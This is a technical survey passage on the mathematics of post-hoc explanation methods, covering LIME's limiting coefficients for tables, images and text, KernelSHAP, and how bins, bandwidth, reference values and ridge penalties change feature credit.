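LIME's default procedure for tables adds quartile bins and distance weights. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that the coefficients still converge to a limit with an explicit formula. The theorem assumes that the columns are numerical, the model's output is bounded over the range of the training data, the instance lies within that range, and the final regression has no penalty. The analysis leaves out feature selection.

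The published formula looks unlike the difference of means, but rearranging it gives the same identity. The weight of a sample is a product with one factor per column, equal to 1 if the column stays in the instance's bin and $e^{-1/(2w^2)}$ if it does not. Weighting independent flags in this way is equivalent to keeping each flag slightly more often. With $B$ bins per column, the effective probability rises from $1/B$ to

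$$\tilde q = \frac{1/B}{1/B + (1 - 1/B)\,e^{-1/(2w^2)}} .$$

With ten columns, quartile bins and a bandwidth of $0.75\sqrt{10}$, the proximity weights raise the probability that a feature falls in the instance's bin from 0.25 to 0.27. The limit coefficient is the mean output when the feature falls in the instance's bin minus the mean output when it falls in any other bin. In both means, each of the other features falls in the instance's bin with probability 0.27.

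The theorem also gives a sufficient number of samples, but that number is far too large to use as a guide. For ten columns, a model with outputs between −1 and 1, an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, it exceeds $10^{20}$. Simulations provide the evidence that the default of 5,000 samples is often enough. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, 100 repeated runs on linear models with 10 and 20 features gave coefficients that clustered around the predicted values.

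With unlimited samples, the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, because means add up. The explanation of a random forest is therefore the average of its trees' explanations. For the same reason, a small change to the model changes the explanation only slightly. If retraining moves the model's output by at most 0.01 everywhere, each mean moves by at most 0.01 and each coefficient by at most 0.02.

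If the model is a sum of single-feature terms, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each coefficient depends only on its own feature's term, so the coefficient for debts depends only on the debts term. The sampler draws the columns independently, so the other terms have the same mean whether or not feature $j$ falls in the instance's bin, and they cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other. This holds only if the model is additive on the scale that the surrogate fits (a later section covers the choice of scale).

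For a linear model with slopes $\lambda_j$, the limit is

$$\beta_j = \lambda_j\Bigl(\mu_{j}^{\text{in}} - \mu_{j}^{\text{out}}\Bigr),$$

where $\mu_j^{\text{in}}$ is the mean sampled value in the instance's bin and $\mu_j^{\text{out}}$ is the average of the means of the other bins. Suppose the bank scores applicants with a linear formula that adds 0.5 points per unit of debt, and the four debt bins have means of 0.5, 1.5, 2.7 and 5.0. The refused applicant is in the top bin, so her coefficient is $0.5 \times (5.0 - 1.57) = 1.72$. An applicant in the bottom bin would get $0.5 \times (0.5 - 3.07) = -1.28$. The opposite signs are reasonable, because high debts raise the first applicant's score and low debts reduce the second's. But neither number is the slope of 0.5, and every feature has its own multiplier.

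Different multipliers also account for the opening section's example, in which Garreau and von Luxburg explained $10x_1 - 10x_2$ and obtained coefficients of 11.4 and −4.1. In their simplified version of LIME, the multipliers were about 1.14 and 0.41. Ranking features by coefficient therefore ranks them by the product of slope and position, not by the model's slopes. The multiplier can also be zero, which gives a feature that the model uses a coefficient of zero, as the next section describes.

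Features the model does not use get a coefficient of zero, even if they are strongly correlated with ones it does use, because independent sampling breaks the correlation. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* illustrates this with a kernel regression on wine data that ignored the last six columns, whose coefficients were zero apart from sampling noise. With enough samples and no penalty, a clearly non-zero coefficient is therefore strong evidence that the model uses the feature. However, a feature the model uses can also get a coefficient of zero, as in exclusive-or.

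### Products and decision trees

The guarantees weaken once features interact. Suppose that the model is a product of single-feature functions, $f(x) = \prod_k f_k(x_k)$. Under independent sampling, the mean of a product is the product of the means, so

$$\beta_j = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[f_j \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f_j \mid z_j = 0]\bigr)\prod_{k\neq j}\mathbb{E}[f_k].$$

The first factor concerns feature $j$. The others are averages over the whole neighbourhood, and their values at the instance have no special role. If one feature's factor averages to zero, every other feature gets a coefficient of zero. For example, exclusive-or can be written as $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}(1-2z_1)(1-2z_2)$. When $q = 1/2$, each bracket averages to zero, so both features get a coefficient of zero.

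A decision tree is a sum of such products. Each leaf corresponds to a rectangular box in the input space where the tree outputs a constant, and the box's indicator function is a product of indicators, one per feature. The explanation of the tree is the sum of the explanations of its boxes, and a box can contribute to the explanation of an instance that lies far outside it.

For example, a rule might output 1 when an applicant's debts and requested loan are both in their top quarter, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 0 for an applicant whose debts are in the top quarter and whose requested loan is in the bottom quarter. With equal weights, the two coefficients for her are as follows:

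- Debts: when they are in her bin, the output is 1 in a quarter of the samples, and otherwise it is always 0. The coefficient is 0.25.
- Requested loan: when it is in her bin, the output is always 0. Otherwise it is 1 in $\frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{4} = \frac{1}{12}$ of the samples. The coefficient is −0.08.

The explanation lists debts first, with the larger coefficient, as the feature that most raises her score. Yet changing only her debts would not alter the output, while asking for a top-quarter loan would change it from 0 to 1. Both coefficients are correct averages over the sampled neighbourhood, but they are misleading when read as effects for this applicant.

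*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reports the same pattern for a regression tree trained on a function with a single bump. Instances far from the bump received large coefficients for the first feature if they fell in the same bin of that feature as the bump, even though the tree was flat around them. The same thing happened with Gaussian kernels. The paper describes this behaviour as undesirable and suggests measuring distance on the raw values as well as the flags.

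It also argues that such artefacts are less visible in high dimensions, because an instance is less likely to line up with a box. That is true of boxes with conditions on many features, since the effect depends on the number of conditions in the rule. Extra columns that the rule ignores do not change the averages, so in a table with fifty columns the two-condition rule above would still give debts a coefficient of about 0.25.

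### Images and text

The results for images are similar, because the sampler keeps each region with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) derived the limit in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*. LIME's image weights depend on the total number of masked regions and are not a product of one factor per region, so the exact formula for a coefficient includes corrections for the other regions. As the bandwidth grows, these corrections vanish and the coefficient approaches the difference of means.

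They tested the formula on a simple detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. If the shape lies within one region and masked regions turn black, that region gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape spans $r$ regions, each of them gets approximately $1/2^{r-1}$, whether it contains a single pixel of the shape or nearly all of it. A different segmentation of the same photograph can therefore halve a region's coefficient, even though the model hasn't changed.

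For a linear model with weight $\lambda_u$ on pixel $u$, the coefficient of a region is the sum of $\lambda_u(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u)$ over its pixels, where $\xi_u$ is the pixel's value and $\bar\xi_u$ its replacement. This formula is sensible when masked regions turn black. But by default, masking replaces each pixel with the region's average colour, and deviations from an average sum to zero. So if the model gives every pixel in a region the same weight, and therefore responds only to the region's brightness, the region's coefficient is exactly zero.

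Garreau and Mardaoui also compared LIME with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along the straight line from the replacement image to the original and multiplies it by the change in each pixel. They summed these values over LIME's regions and compared the two methods' top five regions, measuring overlap as the number of regions in both lists divided by the number in at least one. On 1,000 small images, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. On 1,000 larger photographs, it fell to 0.35 for the deep network Inception V3, compared with about 0.05 for regions chosen at random. The coefficients themselves differed considerably. This kind of agreement shows that smooth models behave roughly linearly under both methods, but not that either method identifies the regions correctly.

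Text requires a different formula because LIME draws the number of deletions first, so a copy that keeps one word has probably kept many others. In a long text, a given word remains in half the copies, but two given words both remain in a third of them, rather than the quarter expected if words were deleted independently. Suppose a spam filter outputs 1 whenever "free" is present and 0 otherwise. Copies that contain "hello" are more likely to contain "free", so their mean output is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for copies without "hello". A plain difference of means would wrongly give "hello" an effect of 1/3.

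The regression corrects for this, because it fits all the flags at once. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, derived the limit, and Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, give it in a compact form for large bandwidths:

$$\beta_j \approx 3\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ kept}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\mathbb{E}[f \mid k \text{ kept}]\Bigr).$$

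For "free" this gives $3(1 - 2/3) = 1$, and for "hello" it gives $3(2/3 - 2/3) = 0$, as it should.

The formula also works for small rules. Mardaoui and Garreau consider a classifier that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review with all three words, the limit with a large bandwidth is 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the others. Deleting any one of the three would not change the output, since the remaining words still satisfy the rule, so a method that altered one word at a time would give all three a zero. Averaging is an advantage here because it finds words that can substitute for one another.

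For linear models, text LIME again returns roughly the right answer up to a factor. The models analysed use TF-IDF values, which measure how frequent a word is in the document and give extra weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Mardaoui and Garreau found that a word's coefficient is about 1.36 times the product of its weight in the model and its TF-IDF value. The factor exceeds 1 because rescaling the TF-IDF vector after words are deleted raises the values of the remaining words. The derivation assumes a large bandwidth and no dominant word, but the prediction also matched runs with default settings on a document of 29 distinct words.

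Lopardo and colleagues extended the theory to a classifier with one layer of attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different words. Such a classifier outputs an average of the words' contributions, weighted by attention. When LIME replaces deleted words with a placeholder, a word's limit coefficient is approximately its attention weight times its contribution, minus the same product for the placeholder, up to a constant factor. A word with a high attention weight therefore gets a small coefficient if later steps of the model cancel its contribution. The gradient has a similar leading term, plus another for how changing a word shifts the attention weights. The result holds approximately for long documents in which no word repeats, and it covers only one layer, whereas practical language models have many.

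### KernelSHAP: the same regression with other weights

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* shows that changing LIME's weights turns its coefficients into Shapley values. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. For a model, let $f(S)$ be the output when the features in the set $S$ are kept and the rest removed. If one adds the features one at a time, each changes the output by some amount, which may depend on the order. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is its average change over all orders:

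$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\bigl[f(S\cup\{j\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

KernelSHAP computes it by fitting the usual linear surrogate to the flags, without a penalty and with the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}, \qquad s = |S| .$$

The weight is infinite for the full set and the empty set, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. With five features, each set of one or four has a weight of 0.2, and each set of two or three has a weight of 0.067. A message reduced to a single word therefore gets the same weight as one missing a single word. KernelSHAP does not favour samples that resemble the instance, so its surrogate is local only in the sense that it explains one prediction.

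A short calculation shows why these weights work. Since the coefficients must add up to $f(\text{all}) - f(\varnothing)$, the fit can only shift credit from one feature to another. At the best fit, moving a little credit from $k$ to $j$ does not reduce the error. Write this condition out and match each set that contains $j$ but not $k$ with the set in which $k$ takes the place of $j$. The result is

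$$\beta_j - \beta_k = \text{weighted average over } T \text{ of } \bigl[f(T\cup\{j\}) - f(T\cup\{k\})\bigr],$$

where $T$ runs over the sets that contain neither feature. There are $\binom{d-2}{s-1}$ matched pairs of size $s$, and multiplying this number by $\pi(S)$ gives $1/d$ for every $s$. Each size therefore has the same total weight. Subtracting two Shapley values gives the same average with the same weights, so all the differences between coefficients agree. Their sums agree as well, and so the coefficients must be equal.

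In the running example the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 and 0, the same slopes as the unweighted fit with $q = 1/2$. The intercept is now 0 instead of −0.075, so the surrogate's output at the instance is exactly 1. The slopes agree because the model contains no product of more than two flags. For a product of $r$ flags, independent sampling gives each feature $q^{r-1}$, while the Shapley value divides the output equally and gives each $1/r$. The two are related, since

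$$\int_0^1 q^{r-1}\,dq = \frac{1}{r} .$$

Every function of 0/1 flags is a sum of such products, and credit adds up across the terms. The Shapley value is therefore the difference of means averaged over all keeping probabilities from 0 to 1, so the user does not have to choose $q$.

The table compares the credit each feature receives when the model outputs 1 only if $r$ features all keep their values. It assumes equal weights for the three LIME samplers and a long document for text.

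| Features in the product, $r$ | Drop if one is removed from the instance | LIME, quartile bins | LIME, image regions | LIME, text | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Tabular LIME gives near-zero coefficients to the features in a rule with four conditions, even when the prediction depends entirely on that rule. Shapley values give these features more of the credit, and they always add up to the change in output.

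KernelSHAP still needs a definition of "removed". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* defines $f(S)$ as the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. In practice, this often means filling in the other features from background data as if all features were independent. For a linear model, the Shapley value is then $\lambda_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$. If debts average 2.4, the refused applicant's debts of 4 would get $0.5 \times 1.6 = 0.8$ points, against 1.72 from LIME's bins. The scores differ because the Shapley value compares her actual debts with the overall average, while LIME compares the mean of her bin with the other bins.

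Exclusive-or remains a problem for KernelSHAP. The output is 0 when both flags are on and when both are off, so the two coefficients must sum to zero, and by symmetry each is zero. The surrogate matches the model exactly at the instance but attributes no effect to either feature, even though removing either one would change the output from 0 to 1.

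## How does the choice of neighbourhood change the credit?

In the limit formulas, each coefficient is an average over the sampled neighbourhood. An analyst shapes that neighbourhood by choosing the bins, the bandwidth, the reference values and whether to draw the features independently. Each choice can change a feature's coefficient even when the explained model and the instance stay the same, and some can remove the feature from the explanation or reverse the sign of its coefficient.

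### Bins

For a linear model, LIME's coefficient is the slope times a multiplier, which is the mean of the instance's bin minus the average of the other bins' means. With $B$ bins whose means average $\bar\mu_j$, the other bins' means average $(B\bar\mu_j - \mu_j^{\text{in}})/(B-1)$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\beta_j = \lambda_j\,\frac{B}{B-1}\,\bigl(\mu_j^{\text{in}} - \bar\mu_j\bigr).$$

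The coefficient therefore depends on how far the instance's bin is from the centre of the data. If the bin is at the centre, the coefficient is zero, no matter how steep the slope is.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* demonstrates this with a linear model of ten features. The training values were uniform between −10 and 10 on every feature, and the instance was near the middle of each range. With four bins, the bin means are about −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and a value just above zero gets a multiplier of $\frac{4}{3} \times 2.5 = 3.3$. With five bins, the means are about −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the middle bin gets a multiplier of zero. Over 100 runs of 5,000 samples, going from four bins to five with the same model and instance brought all ten coefficients close to zero, as the formula predicts.

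LIME's default of four bins prevents this only when the data are roughly symmetric. In the previous section's credit example, with a slope of 0.5 and debt bins whose means were 0.5, 1.5, 2.7 and 5.0, the third bin's coefficient is only 0.18. If the top bin's mean rose from 5.0 to 6.1, that coefficient would be zero. The coefficient also jumps at the edges between bins. A customer with debts of 3.4 gets 0.18 and one with debts of 3.6 gets 1.72, although the bank's scores for them differ by only 0.1 points.

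A coefficient of zero is defensible if the question is how a customer compares with others. In a linear model, the Shapley value of debts is also zero for a customer with average debts. But a zero does not show that the model ignores debts, and an answer that depends on the number of bins is hard to justify. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* objects to the cancellation for this reason and suggests thinner bins, or none, for users who care about the exact value.

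As the bins become thinner, $B/(B-1)$ approaches 1 and the bin's mean approaches the customer's own value, so the coefficient approaches the Shapley value. But thinner bins also make the estimate noisier, because with 20 bins only about 250 of 5,000 samples fall in the customer's bin. They also reduce the credit given to features that act together. When a rule needs two features to stay in their bins, each gets about 1/20 instead of 1/4.

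### Bandwidth

The bandwidth does not appear in the formulas for linear models or any other additive model. With unlimited samples and no penalty, it therefore matters only when features interact.

The bandwidth can greatly change the credit a feature gets from interactions. With a wide bandwidth, the coefficient of feature $j$ is an average effect over the whole table. As the bandwidth shrinks, the effective probability $\tilde q$ that a feature stays in the instance's bin rises towards 1, and the coefficient approaches the mean output in the instance's box minus the mean output when feature $j$ alone leaves its bin.

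Two examples from the previous section show the transition. The first is the rule that requires both debts and requested loan to be in their top quarters, applied to a customer who meets only the condition on debts. Her coefficients are $(1-\tilde q)/3$ for debts and $-\tilde q/3$ for the loan. The second is exclusive-or, where both coefficients are $1 - 2\tilde q$. The table assumes ten columns, quartile bins and no penalty.

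| Bandwidth $w$ | $\tilde q$ | Debts | Requested loan | Exclusive-or, each feature | Expected total weight of 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 0.27 | 0.24 | −0.09 | 0.47 | 2,600 |
| 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.22 | −0.12 | 0.29 | 150 |
| 0.675 | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 4.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.10 | −0.24 | −0.42 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.33 | −1.00 | 0.005 |

With the default bandwidth, the surrogate again ranks debts first. With the narrowest, it gives all the credit to the requested loan and none to debts, which is right for this customer. The exclusive-or coefficients pass through zero and change sign as the bandwidth changes.

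The last column shows why analysts cannot simply choose a narrow bandwidth. At $w = 0.5$, all 5,000 samples together weigh less than the instance's own row and less than the ridge constant of 1. The ridge penalty probably also explains an inconsistency in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, which states that every coefficient tends to zero as the bandwidth does. That cannot be true of the penalty-free limit, because the paper's own formula for linear models does not depend on the bandwidth. Its experiments, however, used the package's default penalty, which pulls the coefficients to zero once the weights are tiny.

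One of those experiments used a kernel regression trained on wine data, with 1,000 samples per explanation and 100 repetitions at each bandwidth. As the bandwidth increased, the coefficients moved from zero to stable values, but the third feature's coefficient changed sign along the way. The same feature of the same wine would therefore appear to raise the prediction at one bandwidth and lower it at another. The paper calls this worrying and recommends large bandwidths, including the default. These make the explanation more stable, but they also bring back the broad averages in the first row of the table.

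Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, found sign changes on a larger scale. They trained a random forest on 80 per cent of the German credit data, which has 1,000 applications and 20 features, and explained its predictions on the rest using two bandwidths: the median distance between pairs of data points, which is a common rule of thumb, and half that distance. Changing the bandwidth reversed the sign of 20 per cent of the coefficients. Some of these may have been small coefficients that sampling noise alone could have flipped, and Amoukou and Brunel do not report how many signs differ between two runs at the same bandwidth. Even so, neither bandwidth is unreasonable, and a user who saw only one set of explanations would have no warning that the other bandwidth could reverse some of the signs.

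They also tested whether LIME's default neighbourhood is local enough to notice which part of a model applies. Their simplest model has six independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1, and outputs

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0,\\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0. \end{cases}$$

With $x_6$ left out of the ranking, LIME placed 53 per cent of the active features (the two in each instance's active sum) in the top two. A global method that gives every instance the same ranking placed 50 per cent there. Much of LIME's poor result comes from the bandwidth. For an instance with $x_6 \le 0$, only 52 per cent of the sample weight falls where $x_6 \le 0$, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ get 52 per cent of their full credit and the inactive $x_3$ and $x_4$ get 48 per cent of theirs. The ranking then depends mainly on which feature values lie furthest from the centre.

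Amoukou and Brunel's own method, R-LOCO, found 97 per cent. It measures how much worse the prediction for each data point gets without each feature, groups points with similar results, and reports each group's average, all without fitting a surrogate. The test model has two clearly separate regimes, which suits a method that looks for groups. On a harder model with interactions, R-LOCO found 67 per cent and LIME 44 per cent.

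Several methods try to choose the bandwidth automatically. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) describes one of them, OptiLIME, as a search for the bandwidth that best balances adherence to the explained model against stability. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which the paper lists as computationally demanding. The two goals conflict because a narrower neighbourhood is usually easier for a straight line to fit but leaves fewer effective samples, so repeated runs agree less. Neither adherence nor stability measures whether the surrogate recovers the true feature effects. In the exclusive-or example, a search that stopped near $w = 0.675$ would produce an explanation in which neither feature matters.

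### Reference values and distance

When the surrogate works with masked regions or deleted words, the reference value takes the place of the other bins. In a linear model, replacing $x_j$ with a reference value $r_j$ lowers the output by $\lambda_j(x_j - r_j)$, which is feature $j$'s coefficient. With the customers' average as the reference value, the refused applicant's debts get 0.8 points, the same as their Shapley value. A reference value of zero would give them 2.0 points, and one of 4 would give them none. If the model uses a threshold, a small change in the reference value can have a large effect. For example, if the bank's model only checks whether debts exceed 3.5, raising the reference value from 3.4 to 3.6 reduces the debts' share of the credit from all to none.

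The reference value also determines how far the samples lie from the instance. In a photograph divided into 50 regions, LIME's image sampler masks about 25. If masking any one region moves the image a distance $\delta$ in pixel space, masking 25 moves it $\sqrt{25}\,\delta = 5\delta$. The network may never have processed anything like the resulting half-masked photograph. LIME computes the sample weights from the flags, not from the pixels, so a copy with regions blacked out gets the same weight as one with the same regions filled with their average colour, even if the black copy is much further from the photograph.

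Tabular data has a similar problem. With ten columns and quartile bins, only about two samples in 5,000 differ from the instance in two columns or fewer. With 20 columns, as in the German credit data, only about one in 50 runs of 5,000 samples contains a sample that differs in five or fewer. A narrow bandwidth gives such samples almost all the weight but doesn't increase their number.

The remedy is to draw samples mostly where the weights are high, instead of drawing them everywhere and giving most of them little weight. For binned columns, the sampler can choose the instance's bin with probability $\tilde q$ and weight every sample equally. The limit is unchanged, and all 5,000 samples count in full. GLIME, which the next section covers, follows this principle. For numerical features without bins, the sampler can pick a random direction from the instance and a distance $r$ with density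 proportional to $\pi(r)\,r^{d-1}$, where $\pi(r)$ is the weight at that distance. The factor $r^{d-1}$ accounts for the greater volume at larger distances in $d$ dimensions.

Even with direct sampling, a wide bandwidth puts most samples far from the instance. With ten standardised features and $w = 2.37$, the density of distances peaks at $r = w\sqrt{d-1} = 7.1$, so a typical sample would lie about seven standard deviations away.

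### Sampling at the decision boundary

Even a well-sampled neighbourhood can be uninformative if the model gives nearly the same output throughout it. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, propose centring the samples on the nearest point where the model's decision changes. In their two-dimensional example, a random forest separates two interlocking half-moons of points. LIME's surrogates for three scattered instances had boundaries with similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each one. The surrogates reflected the overall division between the moons instead of the boundary near each instance.

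Their procedure has three steps:

1. Generate points in a sphere around the instance and enlarge the sphere until it contains a point that the model assigns to the other class.
2. Draw training samples uniformly from a ball around that point.
3. Fit the surrogate to the model's outputs on those samples.

Laugel and colleagues compared this with LIME at its default bandwidth and at a narrower bandwidth tuned for each data set. They measured local fidelity as the area under the ROC curve in a small ball around the instance. This is the probability that the surrogate ranks a random point from one class above a random point from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The explained models were random forests, and the table gives averages over the test sets.

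| Data set | LIME, default bandwidth | LIME, tuned bandwidth | Samples at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the bandwidth closed most of the gap on the half-moons, which have two features, but barely helped on the real data sets. Moving the samples helped on all of them. This is good evidence that LIME's surrogates often misplace the nearby boundary and that tuning the bandwidth alone cannot correct this. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the score rewards separating the classes, whereas LIME fits probabilities. Laugel and colleagues also measure fidelity without checking the coefficients against known effects.

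The coefficients also differ in meaning, because they describe which changes would carry an input across the nearest boundary rather than how the probability varies around the input itself. This is useful to an applicant who wants a different decision. However, the nearest boundary point depends on the units and can be an impossible input. In the opening section's credit model, the refused applicant had debts of 4 and one missed payment, and the bank's limit was a default probability of 0.20. The nearest point at that limit has debts of 3.4 and −0.1 missed payments. If the analyst measured debts in hundredths of annual income, the nearest point would be different.

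### Independent or realistic samples

LIME draws the columns independently, which avoids the loss of precision that correlated features cause and keeps credit away from features the model doesn't use. When two features have a correlation of $\rho$ in the samples, the variance of each coefficient grows by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$. At $\rho = 0.95$ the factor is about 10, so the analyst needs about ten times as many samples for the same precision.

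Drawing each feature independently produces many samples that could not exist. If a table has columns for total debts and card balance, independent draws will include customers whose card balance exceeds their total debts. The bank's model returns a number for such customers, but its training data did not constrain that number. As Amoukou and Brunel point out, the model's behaviour on independent draws may not match its behaviour on observed data. Developers can also build a model that behaves one way on realistic inputs and another way on unrealistic ones, so that explanations based on the unrealistic inputs hide what it does in practice.

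Samples taken from the data, or from a generator trained on the data, reverse both properties. The queries are realistic, but correlated features compete for the same credit, and an unused feature can win. The running example shows how. The model is

$$f(z) = 0.5\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_2 + 0.3\,z_3 z_4,$$

and it ignores the fifth word. Suppose that in real messages the fifth word occurs exactly when the third and fourth occur together. On every realistic sample, $z_5 = z_3z_4$, so least squares returns

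$$g(z) = 0.5\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_2 + 0\,z_3 + 0\,z_4 + 0.3\,z_5 .$$

This surrogate matches the model perfectly, whereas the one fitted to independent samples had an $R^2$ of 0.94. But this surrogate gives all of the phrase's credit to the fifth word, which the model never uses. It is the better choice for predicting the model's output on real messages, but not for finding the effect of deleting the fifth word, since deleting it doesn't change the output.

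Researchers have proposed several ways to obtain realistic samples. MAPLE selects neighbours from the training set, and MeLIME generates them with a model of the data. DLIME replaces random sampling with hierarchical clustering, which groups similar data points step by step. Repeated runs therefore give the same result. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos note that DLIME may miss subtle patterns in the model, and that MeLIME needs domain knowledge to set up.

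*Locally Invariant Explanations*, by Dhurandhar, Ramamurthy and colleagues, compares random and realistic neighbourhoods on five data sets. It also introduces LINEX, which changes how the surrogate is fitted and works with either kind of neighbourhood. LINEX resamples the neighbourhood into two sets, called environments, and fits one linear model to each. It alternates between the models, fitting each to whatever the other leaves unexplained and keeping every coefficient between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. The final explanation is the sum of the two models.

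Suppose that $\gamma = 1$ and that, fitted separately, the two environments would give a feature coefficients of 0.3 and −0.1. The first model's coefficient keeps rising to bring the sum up to 0.3, and the second's keeps falling to bring it down to −0.1, until they reach the limits of 1 and −1 and the sum is zero. If the separate coefficients were 0.3 and 0.1, the first model's would stop at 1 and the second's at −0.9, for a sum of 0.1. Dhurandhar and colleagues prove that, for two environments with independent features and a loose enough overall limit on the coefficients, the sum is zero when the separate coefficients have opposite signs and equals the one closer to zero when their signs match.

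They present this as a way to drop features whose effect reverses near the instance. It seems likely to drop fewer of these features when the two environments are resamples of the same neighbourhood. Both resamples cover the same region, so a feature's two coefficients will differ in sign mainly when its average effect is small compared with the sampling noise. A feature whose effect reverses within the region but has a clearly positive average will keep a positive coefficient. Taking the smaller of two noisy estimates also understates real effects on average.

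The next table gives the mean absolute gap between the surrogate's output and the model's output at the instance, so lower is better. The realistic neighbours came from MAPLE for the medical data and from MeLIME for the other data. Each value is an average over five bandwidths.

| Data set | LIME, random | Ordinary fit, realistic | LINEX, random | LINEX, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
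| Medical expenditure | 0.158 | 0.063 | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| Fashion-MNIST images | 0.162 | 0.001 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.191 | 0.100 | 0.186 | 0.090 |
| Film reviews | 0.079 | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.053 |

Realistic neighbours cut the gap by nearly half or more on every data set, but they did not make the signs of the coefficients more consistent. Dhurandhar and colleagues score sign agreement between explanations of neighbouring instances from 0 (an even split) to 1 (complete agreement). On the iris data, LIME with random neighbours scored 0.65, compared with 0.63 for MeLIME and 0.46 for MAPLE. On the medical data, LIME scored 0.98 and MAPLE 0.96. Correlated samples may make individual coefficients harder to estimate precisely, which could explain these results, but the methods also differ in other ways.

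LINEX improved consistency more than realistic sampling did. With random neighbours on the iris data, it raised sign agreement to 0.80 and cut the average difference between neighbouring explanations from 0.32 to 0.04. Averaging LIME's explanations over the same two environments gave 0.70 and 0.14, so averaging accounts for part of the gain. Improving consistency can reduce fidelity. On Fashion-MNIST, LINEX with realistic neighbours had a gap of 0.100, against 0.001 for MeLIME.

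Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried LINEX on a financial institution's fraud detector. Experts there judged that LINEX's attributions, especially their signs, made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices. For example, a low country perception index implies a high risk of fraud, and LINEX usually gave the index a negative coefficient, whereas LIME often gave it a positive one. The experts' approval shows that the explanations matched their knowledge of fraud, but not that they matched the detector. The detector may have learned the wrong sign for some invoices, and a user checking it for errors would want to see that sign.

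## What does a ridge penalty do to the credit?

A narrow bandwidth can leave the perturbed samples with less total weight than the ridge constant. The coefficients' sizes then depend mainly on the penalty. For independent features, a short calculation gives exactly how much the penalty shrinks each coefficient.

### The shrinkage factor

Let $W = \sum_i \pi_i$ be the total weight of the samples, $v_j$ the weighted variance of flag $j$, and $c_j$ its weighted covariance with the model's output. LIME's final regression penalises the coefficients but not the intercept. The intercept is therefore free to absorb the averages, and the fit is the same as if every flag and every output were measured from its weighted mean. If the flags are also uncorrelated under the weights, the objective splits into a separate problem for each feature. Apart from a constant, the part that involves $\beta_j$ is

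$$W\bigl(v_j\beta_j^2 - 2c_j\beta_j\bigr) + \lambda\beta_j^2 .$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\beta_j = \frac{W c_j}{W v_j + \lambda} = \frac{c_j}{v_j}\times\frac{W v_j}{W v_j + \lambda} .$$

The ratio $c_j/v_j$ is the least-squares coefficient, and the other ratio is the *shrinkage factor*. The shrinkage factor is close to 1 when $Wv_j$ is much larger than $\lambda$, 1/2 when the two are equal, and close to 0 when $Wv_j$ is much smaller than $\lambda$.

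In the running example, all 32 combinations have a weight of 1 and each flag has a variance of 1/4, so $Wv = 8$. With the package's ridge constant of 1, the factor is 8/9. The coefficients fall from 0.5, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 and 0 to 0.44, 0.18, 0.13, 0.13 and 0. The surrogate's prediction for the complete message falls from 0.925 to 0.87, because the penalty pulls it towards the average output of 0.425.

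### When the ranking changes

If every feature has the same variance, the penalty multiplies all the coefficients by the same number, so their order, signs and relative sizes stay the same. This holds for numerical columns with quartile bins, because every flag has the same probability of being 1.

Categorical columns are different, because LIME keeps a category with probability equal to its frequency in the training data. Suppose the total weight is only 20 and $\lambda = 1$. A flag with a frequency of one half has a variance of 0.25 and a factor of $5/6 = 0.83$, while a flag with a frequency of 1 per cent has a variance of about 0.01 and a factor of 0.17. If the rare flag has a least-squares coefficient of 0.30 and the common one has 0.10, ridge shrinks them to 0.05 and 0.08, which reverses their order. With the default settings for a ten-column table, the rare flag's factor is about 0.96,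 so the order can reverse only if the two coefficients were nearly equal to begin with.

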